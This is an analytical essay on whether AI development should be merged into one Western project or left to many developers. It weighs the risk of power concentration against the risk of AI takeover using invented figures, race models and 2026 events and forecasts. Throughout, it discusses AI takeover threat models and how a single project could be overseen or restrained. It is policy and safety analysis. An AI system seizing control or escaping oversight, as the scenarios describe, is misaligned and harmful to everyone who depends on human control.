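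Suppose, then, that a lasting lead brings the risk of concentration to 50% under both options. Without such a lead, the risk is 20% with a centralized project and zero with many developers. At even odds, these still average to the original 35% and 25%. The takeover risks are also as before, 6 points for the centralized project and 10 for many developers. The total harm, in points, is then:

| | Many developers | Centralized project |
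|---|---|---|
| One developer gains a lasting lead | 60 | 56 |
| No developer gains a lasting lead | 10 | 26 |
| Average at even odds | 35 | 41 |

A government that knew a lasting lead was coming should now centralize, which would save 4 points. If it knew there would be no such lead, it should keep many developers, as it would have done anyway. The two answers are equally likely, so finding out is worth half of 4, or 2 points. Finding out would also move the headline probability by 23 points, from 27% to either 50% or 4%. That is nearly 14 times the average effect of the checks question, although the checks question was worth slightly more to the government.

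A concentration risk of zero is too optimistic, since replacing labour could concentrate power even among evenly matched developers. Raising the risk to 10% would make the choice very close on present information, at 40 points to 41, but learning the answer would still be worth 2 points.

Centralizing gains 4 points if there will be a lasting lead and loses 16 if there won't, so it is the better choice only if the chance of a lead is above the break-even point of 16 ÷ (16 + 4), or 80%. Someone who puts that chance at 20% should have a headline probability of about 13%, and someone who puts it at 70% should have one of about 36%. Despite their very different forecasts, both should choose many developers, because both put the chance of a lead below 80%.

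Even a yes might not justify switching to the centralized project. That project's takeover risk was lower because it could stop and test its systems, but a company with an enormous lead could do that too. If the company's takeover risk also fell to 6 points, both options would total 56, and knowing the answer to the lead question would again not improve the choice. The case for centralizing would then need another basis, such as companies having already cut corners on safety before one of them got ahead.

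### Is a single project inevitable?

Some advocates of centralizing think AI development will end up in a single project whatever governments do now, so governments might as well start designing a good one. In the example, this view is similar to putting the chance of a lasting lead close to 100%, well above the break-even point.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) agrees that if centralization is coming, working on a good version early would be better. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can.) But the paper rejects the premise that centralization is coming, and answers three arguments for it.

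One argument is that training will become too expensive for more than one developer. Forethought replies that rising costs suggest there will be fewer projects, but not necessarily only one. If the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it, two developers can split the market and both cover their costs. Competition may also produce enough innovation to justify the duplicated spending, and antitrust law discourages monopolies.

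Another is that governments will want control for national security. Forethought expects heavy government involvement, but points out that governments can also work through defence contracts and partnerships with several companies.

The remaining argument is that the first developer to automate AI research might improve its systems so quickly that it gained a decisive strategic advantage, enough of an edge to overpower everyone else. Forethought takes this danger very seriously and proposes ways to prevent it. Outsiders could oversee how the leader trains and uses its AI, so that it couldn't seek influence illegitimately. Governments could require it to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, so that it couldn't hoard them or charge monopoly prices.

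Governments could also make the leader sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute combines raw computing power with improvements in algorithms. If competitors could always buy such a model, the leader's advantage in effective compute could never grow much beyond a factor of ten. Forethought thinks that policies like these, if governments implemented them well, could make a decisive advantage very unlikely, although the leader would still be hugely powerful.

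These remedies add another option to the calculation. Suppose that together they cut the concentration risk after a lasting lead from 50% to 30%, and that their drawbacks are equivalent to 3 points of harm. Having many developers with the remedies would then total 43 points after a lasting lead, compared with 56 for the centralized project. Learning that there would be a lasting lead would then be a reason to impose the remedies instead of centralizing. The remedies would be better than centralizing as long as they cut the concentration risk by more than 7 points.

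On those figures, a government should worry less about whether a lead will appear than about whether it could enforce the remedies, which is far from certain. 80,000 Hours observes that if an enormous intelligence explosion gave one developer exclusive access to overwhelmingly capable AI, what happened next would arguably be up to that developer. Forethought calls its note rough and says that centralization might be more inevitable than it thinks, adding that its researchers aren't very close to the US government.

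### What recent evidence implies about the lead

The evidence on research automation changed considerably in November 2026. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic and concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

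This should raise an estimate like Davidson's, because it is evidence that the driver he watches most closely is already operating. Its effect on the lead is less clear. Suppose the leading developer is three months ahead, and each developer's research doubles in speed when its AI reaches a certain level. In the three months before its competitor reaches that level, the leader makes six months of progress at the old pace while the competitor makes three. Measured at the old pace, the lead grows from three months to six. With a tenfold speedup, it would grow to 30.

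In both cases, the competitor is still only three months behind in calendar time. Whether the lead lasts depends on what the leader can do in three months that others can't undo, such as taking control of something important or holding its competitor back. If it can't do anything like this, or if the acceleration soon fades, the competitor may catch up before the difference matters.

METR studied only one company closely, so it can't tell us whether Anthropic's lead is growing. Its estimate fell to 1.4 times the earlier pace when it included models from other developers. A growing lead could explain the drop, but Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two other explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

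The redactions may reveal more. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". If that is right, Anthropic knows things about speeding up research that some competitors don't, and people outside the company can't judge how much of an advantage this gives it.

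In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Even with unusual access for an outside group, METR could reach that conclusion only some months later, so governments might be equally late in learning that a developer had pulled ahead.

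The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shortened its timelines five days after METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the best human research team in the world and no AI. Previously, even the most bullish of them had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

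That is a forecast of when the lead might start to grow, not how large it would become. Two companies could cross the threshold a week apart in 2027, or one could cross it in 2035 with nobody close behind. An earlier date raises the probability of power concentration within any fixed period and leaves less time to put Forethought's remedies in place. But it is a reason to prefer a centralized project over many developers only if early automation is more likely than later automation to produce a single runaway leader, and we can't infer that from the date.

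Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a different view of how much a lead would be worth. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI is transformative and will probably keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously. But they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on capability.

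If so, a developer could be far ahead in capability and still have to wait for armies, ministries and companies to adopt its systems. Competitors, courts and legislators would have time to respond, and a three-month lead would give the developer much less power than in Davidson's scenarios. That would lower the 50% risk shown in the table for many developers and strengthen the case for keeping many developers. Slow adoption would do less to reduce the risk from exclusive access, which doesn't depend on wide adoption.

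The AI Futures Project and Kapoor and colleagues disagree about dates, but their disagreement also raises the more useful question of how long a developer would need to turn a lead in capability into control over institutions, and whether competitors would catch up first.

Foreign policy experts are just as divided about whether the ability to build frontier AI will spread. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal surveyed people connected with the Council on Foreign Relations between April and June 2026. They found that 46% expected only two or three actors to be able to build frontier models in 2035, while 54% expected the ability to spread to dozens. Only 10% placed themselves near the middle of the scale.

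In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, Brandt and Segal suggest that the two camps disagree about technology. One expects better AI to keep requiring more data and computing power, which few can afford. The other expects breakthroughs that make frontier models smaller and cheaper. That disagreement would be worth investigating, but the survey is weak evidence about which side is right. Only 32% of respondents aged 65 or over expected concentration, compared with 61% of those aged 35 to 49, and the older group was much larger. Two or three evenly matched developers would also differ greatly from one with a lasting lead.

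More than 60% of respondents said that nationalizing a frontier AI company would concentrate capabilities further. Someone forecasting 2035 can treat nationalization as an uncertain event that could change the probability, but a government can't when it is the one deciding whether to nationalize.

### How much effort the problem deserves

The headline probability does directly affect one choice, which is how much effort to spend on extreme power concentration compared with other problems. Suppose a research programme would remove a hundredth of the risk. That is 0.2 percentage points if the risk is 20%, and 0.02 points if it is 2%. A philanthropist choosing between this programme and one on pandemics should care a great deal which figure is right.

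Even here, some disagreements about the probability may not matter yet, because so few people work on the problem. 80,000 Hours knew of a few dozen and, as of September 2025, of only one public grant programme, worth $4 million. Two people who put the risk at 5% and 25% could easily agree that this is too little, though they would disagree about when to stop adding people and money.

We also can't tell from the probability whether a particular piece of work would help. 80,000 Hours ranks the problem among the world's most pressing, yet advises most people to bear it in mind rather than work on it directly for now. Clumsy efforts might give ambitious people the idea of seizing power, or start a scramble to seize it first. If a programme would raise the risk by a hundredth, a higher initial probability makes the programme worse to fund.

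## What would settle whether one AI project is better than many?

In the invented figures used so far, a centralized project cut the risk of AI takeover by 4 points and raised the risk of power concentration by 10. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, by Forethought, examines what might cause such differences but doesn't estimate their size. The paper considers merging all Western AGI projects, or closing all but the leading one, and assumes "Western" will mostly mean American.

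### What a merger would change

With no domestic competitor to beat, a single project would have less reason to hurry and neglect safety. Forethought expects this benefit but thinks it could be small. Teams inside one project can race each other, and regulation could slow several companies without merging them. Competition can also improve safety. Companies have reasons to look for faults in one another's systems, to publish safety research to look responsible, and to build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference.

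Merging AI projects into one could make the race with China better or worse. Pooling Western computing power should speed up the US and widen its lead, which would let it slow down later, when the systems become dangerous. But China might centralize too. A merged project might be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might try to hold it back, for instance by blockading Taiwan. If the government justified the merger as a way to beat China, pausing would be politically harder.

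Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power. The merged project would have more resources than any one company would have without the merger, and it would have no Western competitor with the expertise and motive to expose its wrongdoing. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems widely and cheaply, so everyone else would have weaker AI. And because there is only one president, a single project would probably have closer ties to the White House than each of several would.

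A merger would also affect how easily someone could steal model weights. One project might have fewer systems to defend and could draw on the government's own protection, but it would be a more tempting target, and attackers might start earlier. Forethought thinks a merger is more likely to stop weaker groups from stealing the weights than to stop China, which has the resources to keep trying and would have a stronger motive.

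### The verdict and what could overturn it

Forethought concludes that it is very unclear whether centralizing AI development would be good or bad. Its best guess is that centralizing is probably net bad, because the extra concentration of power would outweigh the modest benefits it expects.

It then lists seven ways this guess could be wrong, which the table rephrases as questions. The doubts are Forethought's, but most of the suggestions about evidence are not in the paper.

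| Question | Answer that would favour one project | Answer that would leave the advice standing | Evidence that could tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone bind a single project? | Outsiders could still stop it once it was powerful | It could ignore them | A detailed legal design, and serious attempts to defeat it |
| Can several companies protect their weights? | Only a single project could keep a determined state out | Government help could protect several | Government hackers' attempts to steal weights |
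| Can rules restrain racing between Western companies? | Companies cut corners despite the rules | Companies accept costly delays | Whether a company ever holds back a model because of an audit |
| Would China speed up in response? | Less than the US would | As much as the US, or more | China's supply of chips, and its reaction to earlier US moves |
| Which versions are within reach? | The government could run a project well but couldn't regulate companies well | It could do both about equally well, or regulate better | The record of the agencies that would do each job |
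| Is one project inevitable? | Yes | No | Whether the leader's advantage keeps growing |
| How do the risks compare? | Takeover or the spread of catastrophic weapons matters much more than concentration | Concentration matters about as much | Research on how hard alignment is, and a judgement about values |

An answer in the second column would reverse the advice only if its effect were large enough. For example, proof that a merged project could protect its weights better would not justify a merger if stolen weights added little to the total risk.

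### The case for one project

Advocates argue that centralizing AI development would let developers go more slowly and spend more on safety. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes developers who wish, or claim to wish, to do this but can't because the others would overtake them. A unified project could choose its own balance between speed and caution. The paper discusses a global project, with everyone else still under restrictions, and acknowledges that such a project could become powerful compared with any one of its member states.

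Critics of Forethought's paper add that each extra developer is another chance for something to go irreversibly wrong. If five developers each had an independent 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so is about 14%, compared with 3% for a single, equally careful project. But the chances may not be independent, because developers use similar methods and may share blind spots. If they do, five developers are not much more dangerous than one.

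Another argument for a government-led project is that it could guard against concentrated power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes a scenario in which an intelligence explosion is so large that the first AGI project effectively becomes the world's government. Whoever runs that project decides whose instructions its AI follows. In a private company, that would probably be the chief executive or the largest shareholders, and nobody designed corporate boards to govern political power. A coalition of democracies would be safer because if one member became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. Members would have fixed, weighted votes and a binding commitment to renegotiate the arrangement after some years, as the members of the satellite organization Intelsat did.

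This is compatible with Forethought's verdict against centralizing. The note describes what would be desirable if one project were going to end up in charge, and leaves open whether to plan for that. It also argues that a company is the least likely kind of project to end up in charge, because its government has far more force and can monitor the company or take it over.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also favors a US-led project with allies. It predicts that an allied project would be more secure than a company's, though less secure than a national one. But it warns that a national project would alarm other states and concentrate a lot of power, which someone could use to undermine democracy. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, appeared to have a national project in mind in 2024, when it urged a "Manhattan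 Project-like program" for racing to AGI (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). People who support a single project because it could be cautious might therefore get one intended to speed up development.

### Could anyone restrain it?

Opponents sometimes compare a single successful project to the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its owner enormous power and corrupts people who try to use it for good. They argue that most people behave reasonably well partly because they depend on others who have similar power and can push back. People who no longer need anyone lose that pressure, and their position attracts others who want power for its own sake. But opponents would object even to rulers who stayed good, because everyone else would still live at their mercy.

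Evidence that outsiders could restrain a single project would largely answer the worry about corruption. It would not fully answer the objection to living at somebody's mercy, because that objection depends on values as well as facts. Several projects of similar strength would ease both concerns unless the projects colluded.

Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether to centralize, proposes checks for a project run by the US government. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to veto key decisions, such as training a new model or giving a system wider permissions. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Staff who disagreed about a risk could take the dispute to a dissent channel, where it would have to be resolved, and a representative would keep them anonymous. A risk-monitoring team, separate from the people managing the risks,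 would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage.

Most of these checks are meant to prevent accidents and loss of control. The proposal mentions internal power grabs mainly as one of several emergencies that a geopolitics division would plan for. A board that could refuse a training run would also help against a power grab, provided the project's leaders obeyed it.

Forethought asks what would stop them from ignoring it once they had enormous power. Companies sell access to their models because they would lose customers if they didn't. A single project would sell access only because of a policy, and governments can drop policies. Forethought has seen no plan that seems nearly robust enough. In the earlier example, centralizing was worthwhile only if the checks had at least a 60% chance of holding, and Forethought would presumably give existing plans a lower chance than that.

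It does suggest one design that would leave the project with less power to abuse. The project would be allowed only to train base models and test their safety. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. Journalists, courts and legislators would then have strong AI of their own. But the project would still hold the weights of the best models, and somebody would need to notice and respond if it stopped sharing.

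Governments could test a design like this before building anything. They could ask lawyers whether the board could really overrule a president, and pay people to play a director trying to get around the rules. Success at restraining ordinary agencies would be weaker evidence, because no agency has ever had far better AI than its overseers had.

### Can several companies keep their weights safe?

Forethought sees no reason in principle why the government couldn't protect several companies, but admits that it isn't expert in security. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report's finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to keep a determined state from stealing their model weights. That finding supports helping companies, but it supports merging them only if the government couldn't protect several at once.

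The answer also depends on how many companies have weights worth stealing. Suppose three companies have equally good models, and each has an independent 20% chance of losing its weights to China. China then has a 49% chance of stealing at least one set, so a merged project would be safer even if it were twice as likely as any one company to lose its weights. But if one company were far ahead, only the theft of its weights would matter much, and a merged project would be safer only if its own risk were below 20%. The break-even risk falls from 49% towards 20% as the leader pulls away from the others.

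### Does competition make developers less careful?

Researchers have built formal models of AI races to study this question. One of the earliest, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), has n teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest ability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

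In the model, a team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a competitor's AI works. The quantity e, called enmity, measures how much teams mind losing to each other.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's ability, even its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a competitor is worth s × e. But the team has a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. These effects balance when:

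> s = μ ÷ (e × n)

The chance of disaster is 1 − s, or zero if μ is at least e × n. If μ and e both equal 1, the chance is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

The model's assumptions imply that a lone team would never cause a disaster, because it has nothing to gain by cutting safety. The model leaves out honest mistakes, pressure from a foreign competitor, and anything the winner might do with its power, so we can't use it to judge how safe a real monopoly would be.

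Fewer teams are not always safer, either. If each team knows its own ability but not the others', only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors. With e at 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72% when cutting corners gains a lot of ground (μ = 1), but lowers it from 2.1% to 0.5% when skill decides the race (μ = 6).

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed and makes AGI more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives. If there are enough firms, they all keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe caused by a competitor would hurt them anyway.

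These results seem to favour centralizing, but the model leads to less drastic policies. UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three researchers work, reports that the researchers favour fewer competitors with enough resources for both speed and safety. They also see merit in a cautious public project that would encourage private competitors to be more careful. That option keeps several developers, so it is neither of the two choices in Forethought's title.

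Competition can also push firms to spend more on safety, although it reduces the profits they have to spend (*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, 2026). *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may release AI too early to gain a first-mover advantage, or delay release to learn from a competitor's experience.

The answer depends heavily on how valuable it is to be first. Writers in Lawfare argue that AI competition has no finish line, that rivals quickly copy what the leader learns, and that few AI products lock customers in. If so, a team loses less by coming second, which would mean a lower e in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Halving e in the first example would cut the risk from 50% to zero with two teams, and from 80% to 60% with five. An intelligence explosion would make being first matter much more.

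The models also differ on whether more information makes a race safer. In the two-team example, showing both teams everyone's ability would raise the risk from 50% to 67%, because a leader takes more risks when it can see that a competitor is close. But teams in that model choose their level of safety and can't respond to each other later. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two firms decide when to stop for good. Both stop by a definite point if each immediately sees the other stop, but they may race until disaster if the news travels too slowly. Faster news can backfire when the firms only partly trust each other, since each may wait for the other to stop first.

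Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) allows companies to slow down and speed up again, as real ones can, and assumes that danger appears only when AI gets ahead of safety research. Under these assumptions, two evenly matched firms would gain from jointly slowing to the pace of safety research only if the danger of racing outweighed the extra profit growth. For example, if racing made profits grow 20 percentage points a year faster, the firms would gain from joint restraint only once racing carried a risk of disaster equivalent to about 20% a year. Most of the public would presumably want them to slow down at a much lower risk. Restraint is also harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest models from each other for a while.

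### Can rules restrain several companies?

Companies may therefore need outside rules to slow down without merging. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow AI development together, and leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly agreed. Six days later, paying users of their chatbots sued the companies. The plaintiffs claim that the agreement to slow down broke antitrust law and would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

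The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they don't object to companies asking for regulation. If the courts side with them, companies will need a law or government permission to slow down together. Amodei had already asked the government to mediate talks about doing so "or at least enable" them. If the plaintiffs won and Congress also failed to act, the case for centralizing would be stronger. A ruling for the companies would make it easier to slow down while keeping many developers. We can't infer much about which ruling is more likely from the filing of a lawsuit.

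The White House accord that six companies signed on 29 September instead tests whether companies keep voluntary promises. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. Companies should monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor to assess it, and have an independent board committee oversee everything. President Trump called the accord morally binding.

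In early December, the companies agreed to deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies also "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the end of January, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

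If companies missed even these deadlines, that would be strong evidence against relying on voluntary restraint. Meeting them would be only weak evidence for it, because hiring an auditor costs little compared with delaying a valuable model after a bad audit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to less cautious competitors, and finds limited evidence about how well voluntary measures work in the long run. Companies could also comply in full and still race each other, because none of the accord's four layers limits how fast they develop AI.

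State laws are harder to back out of. In July 2026, the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* that Illinois had become the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Those audits start in 2028, a year after the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect AI to replace the best human researchers. If the forecasters are right, much of the evidence about whether audits work will come too late to inform this decision.

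The public might not see the evidence anyway. In September, the advocacy group ARI organized the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which asked the president to publish the federal government's framework for reviewing frontier models. The framework is voluntary and the review process is confidential, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had made any company more careful.

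### Would China speed up?

Suppose US companies are 24 months from a dangerous level of AI and China is 30 months away. A merger makes US progress 20% faster, so the US gets there in 20 months. If China doesn't react, the US lead grows from 6 months to 10. If China also becomes 20% faster, it arrives in 25 months and the lead shrinks to 5. China could cancel the gain by speeding up about 15%, which is less than the US speed-up.

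Forethought can imagine China falling short of that, either because it lacks computing power or because the American merger goes surprisingly well. Analysts can study China's computing power now, but they can't observe how China reacts to a merger until one happens. China might also do more than speed up. In a note on world government, Forethought warns that countries outside a project might steal model weights, take shortcuts on safety or launch military strikes if they expected the project to rule them. It recommends offering them large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty.

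The size of the lead also matters less than whether anyone can use it. If several American companies are a few months apart, none of them can pause for six months without falling behind a domestic competitor. A single project could use its whole lead over China to work on safety. This is a strong argument for merging the companies' projects, but it holds only if the government would let the merged project pause.

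One critic of Forethought's discussion of weight theft argued that the merged project and the separate companies should be compared at the same level of capability, not on the same date. In the example, the merged project has dangerous AI in month 20 and the companies reach that level in month 24, so a comparison in month 20 makes the merged project look riskier and more worth attacking. The fairer comparison is between a merged project with 20 months to prepare its defences and companies with 24.

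On that comparison, a merger that speeds up progress leaves less time to prepare. If China doesn't speed up in response, the project could make up for this by pausing for four months once it had the dangerous system. That might even be an improvement, since Forethought thinks safety work is especially valuable between human-level AI and superintelligence. If China speeds up, the same pause would use up most of the lead. Some critics expect a merger to slow progress, which would give more time to prepare but shrink the lead over China.

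### Good and bad versions

Forethought concludes that whether each arrangement is a good or bad version seems to matter much more than whether there is one project or many. A centralized project could be an accountable body that shares its technology or a monopoly that gives a few well-connected people unchecked power. A government overseeing many companies could prevent dangerous behaviour or waste the companies' time and safety budgets on badly targeted rules.

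Power can still be concentrated when there are many companies. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that business ties between AI companies became more concentrated between December 2022 and June 2026, even as the number of companies grew. The measure counts these ties but ignores their size. Weighting companies by market share would probably show even more concentration, according to the paper.

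Forethought's claim is a judgement without numerical estimates, but we can use hypothetical numbers to illustrate what it would imply. Suppose total harm with many developers is 20 points in the good version and 50 in the bad one, while total harm with a centralized project is 27 points in the good version and 55 in the bad one. If the good and bad versions are equally likely, the averages are the original 35 and 41. The two arrangements then differ by 6 points on average, while the good and bad versions of each differ by about 30.

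A government would therefore do better to ask which versions of each arrangement it could get than whether one project is better than many. If the quality of the two arrangements were independent, there would be a one in four chance that the centralized project would be good and the many-developer version bad. Centralizing would save 23 points in that case, so learning which versions were available would be worth 5.75 points.

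But Forethought suspects that the good versions of a centralized project and of many developers go together, because both depend on the US government doing its job well. If they always did, many developers would be better by 7 points under a competent government and by 5 under an incompetent one, so learning which kind of government to expect would not change the choice. Improving the government's competence would still help a lot. Raising the chance of a good version from 50% to 70% would cut the expected harm with many developers by 6 points, as much as choosing many developers over a centralized project does.

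## How does the risk of AI takeover change the recommendation?

Merging AI projects would concentrate power but might make AI takeover less likely, so even a competent government would have to weigh the two dangers against each other. A person's forecast of AI takeover can therefore determine which policy on concentrated power they should support, even if it hardly affects their forecast of concentrated power.

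### Two break-even points

In the invented example, a centralized project cuts the chance of takeover from 10% to 6% but raises the chance of concentrated power by 10 percentage points. It is therefore the better choice only for people who consider takeover more than 2.5 times as bad as concentrated power.

That calculation fixes the probabilities and varies the values. We can instead treat the two outcomes as equally bad and vary the chance of takeover with many developers. Suppose centralizing always removes 40% of that chance, as it does in the example, and adds 10 percentage points of concentration risk. Centralizing is then better only if the 40% it removes is more than 10 points, which means the chance of takeover with many developers must be above 25%.

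Both results come from one condition for centralizing:

> w × r × T > c

Here w is how many times as bad takeover is as concentration, T is the baseline, r is the share of it that centralizing removes, and c is the number of points of concentration risk that centralizing adds. With r at 40% and c at 10 points, the break-even baseline is 25% divided by w:

| How bad takeover is compared with concentration | Baseline above which centralizing is better |
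|---|---|
| Half as bad | 50% |
| Equally bad | 25% |
| 2.5 times as bad | 10% |
| 5 times as bad | 5% |
| 10 times as bad | 2.5% |

Someone who puts the baseline risk of takeover at 6% and considers takeover five times as bad as concentrated power should favor centralizing, while someone who puts it at 20% and considers the two equally bad should not, even though they think takeover is more than three times as likely. The recommendation depends just as much on c, the amount that centralizing adds to the risk of concentrated power. If good checks on the project reduced c from 10 percentage points to 4, the break-even baseline would fall from 25% to 10% for someone who considers the two outcomes equally bad.

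The condition slightly overstates the case for centralization. A few people can't rule a world that AI systems have already taken over, so preventing a takeover leaves open the chance that people seize power instead. Including this effect, which the condition omits, raises the break-even baseline at equal weights to about 27%.

Centralizing might also reduce dangers that the example leaves out. 80,000 Hours notes that catastrophic misuse of AI, such as making biological weapons, would be much less likely if only one actor had dangerous capabilities. If a centralized project also removed 3 points of misuse risk, the break-even weight would fall to 1.75 and the break-even baseline to 17.5%. But 80,000 Hours also argues that regulation, international coordination and better safety techniques could manage these risks without concentrating power, and that the struggle to become the one actor in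 charge might make powerful people take more dangerous gambles.

### If centralizing makes takeover more likely

Forethought thinks centralizing could raise or lower takeover risk, depending partly on whether it intensifies the race with China. If it does, and the chance of takeover rises from 10% to 12%, centralizing adds 2w points of harm to the 10 from concentration. No weight w on takeover can make that worthwhile, and the more weight someone gives takeover, the more they should oppose centralizing.

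So it is pointless to argue about how much worse takeover is, as a way of choosing between the two arrangements, unless centralizing would reduce it. The size of the baseline and the direction of the effect can also depend on each other in this way. Suppose there is a one in five chance that the baseline is 40% and a four in five chance that it is 2.5%, which averages to the original 10%. Centralizing is equally likely to cut this risk by 40% or, because of China's response, to raise it by 20%. With equal weights, centralizing changes total harm as follows:

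| | Takeover risk falls by 40% | Takeover risk rises by 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline is 40% | 6 points less harm | 18 points more |
| Baseline is 2.5% | 9 points more | 10.5 points more |

A government that learned only that the baseline was 40%, or only that centralizing would cut takeover risk, would still expect centralizing to add 6 points of harm on average, so its choice would not change. Learning both would reduce expected harm by 0.6 points, because there is a one in ten chance of finding that centralizing would reduce harm by 6 points.

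Research on China's response is worth 3 points to someone convinced that the baseline is 40%, and nothing to someone convinced that it is 2.5%. These two people could disagree about whether to fund the research while agreeing on everything about China.

### How high do people put the risk?

Forethought's researchers put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. They doubt that takeover risk is high enough to outweigh the risk of concentrated power, but admit that they "haven't modeled it out". If their estimate is right and the two outcomes are weighted equally, even a project that eliminated takeover risk would not make up for the example's 10 extra points of concentration risk.

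The paper's reasoning depends partly on that low estimate. One commenter objected that it depends entirely on the estimate, since concentrated human power matters only if humans remain in control of AI. But Forethought also thinks centralizing would do little to reduce takeover risk, because China would speed up and regulation could restrain Western companies anyway. With a baseline risk of 50%, centralizing would lower the risk by 20 percentage points if it removed 40% of it, but by only 5 if it removed 10%. A reader has to reject both the low estimate and the judgement that centralizing would help little, or give takeover much more weight, to reverse Forethought's conclusion.

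Some estimates are now far higher. Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a safety research group, and recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said the chance of takeover in the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He thought it would be significantly higher if developers skipped precautions that slowed them down. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that he put the risk over three years near 50% if the companies took no proactive steps.

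Christiano's baseline of 50% is twice the break-even point at equal weights, so he should favour centralizing if the example's other figures hold. But the example compares a centralized project with many developers behaving as they do now, and his estimate depends on what the developers do.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that the board member wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which might take 6 to 12 months. He was speaking as a private citizen and conceded that few people share this view. He does not propose a merger, but his reasoning also bears on centralization. If a developer slowed down for safety while its secrets were easy to steal, an adversary could take them and race ahead. A single project with poor security would face the same problem, so it might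 be unable to slow down even without domestic competitors.

The timing of the risk matters too. A steady 10% risk of takeover each year adds up to about 27% over three years, close to the break-even baseline at equal weights. But if a centralized project took a year to set up, it could reduce only the 17 points of risk in the second and third years. A 40% reduction would remove about 7 points, less than the 10 needed to break even. Fear of a takeover within months is therefore a better argument for measures that companies could adopt now than for a merger.

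Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project is more pessimistic still. He expects AI takeover by default, and in an interview with Rodriguez he gives only 25–30% odds to a better future he describes. In that future, countries use verification systems built into hardware to enforce agreements on AI development, and democratic processes decide what values superintelligent systems should have. He includes democratic control because a handful of these systems would effectively control everything. Although he thinks takeover is likely, he does not treat concentrated power as a minor concern.

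### Is rule by a few as bad as losing control?

The weight w depends on how bad each outcome would be, so better forecasts can't determine it. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports Christiano's view that anyone trying to stop AI systems after a takeover would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during or shortly after the transition.

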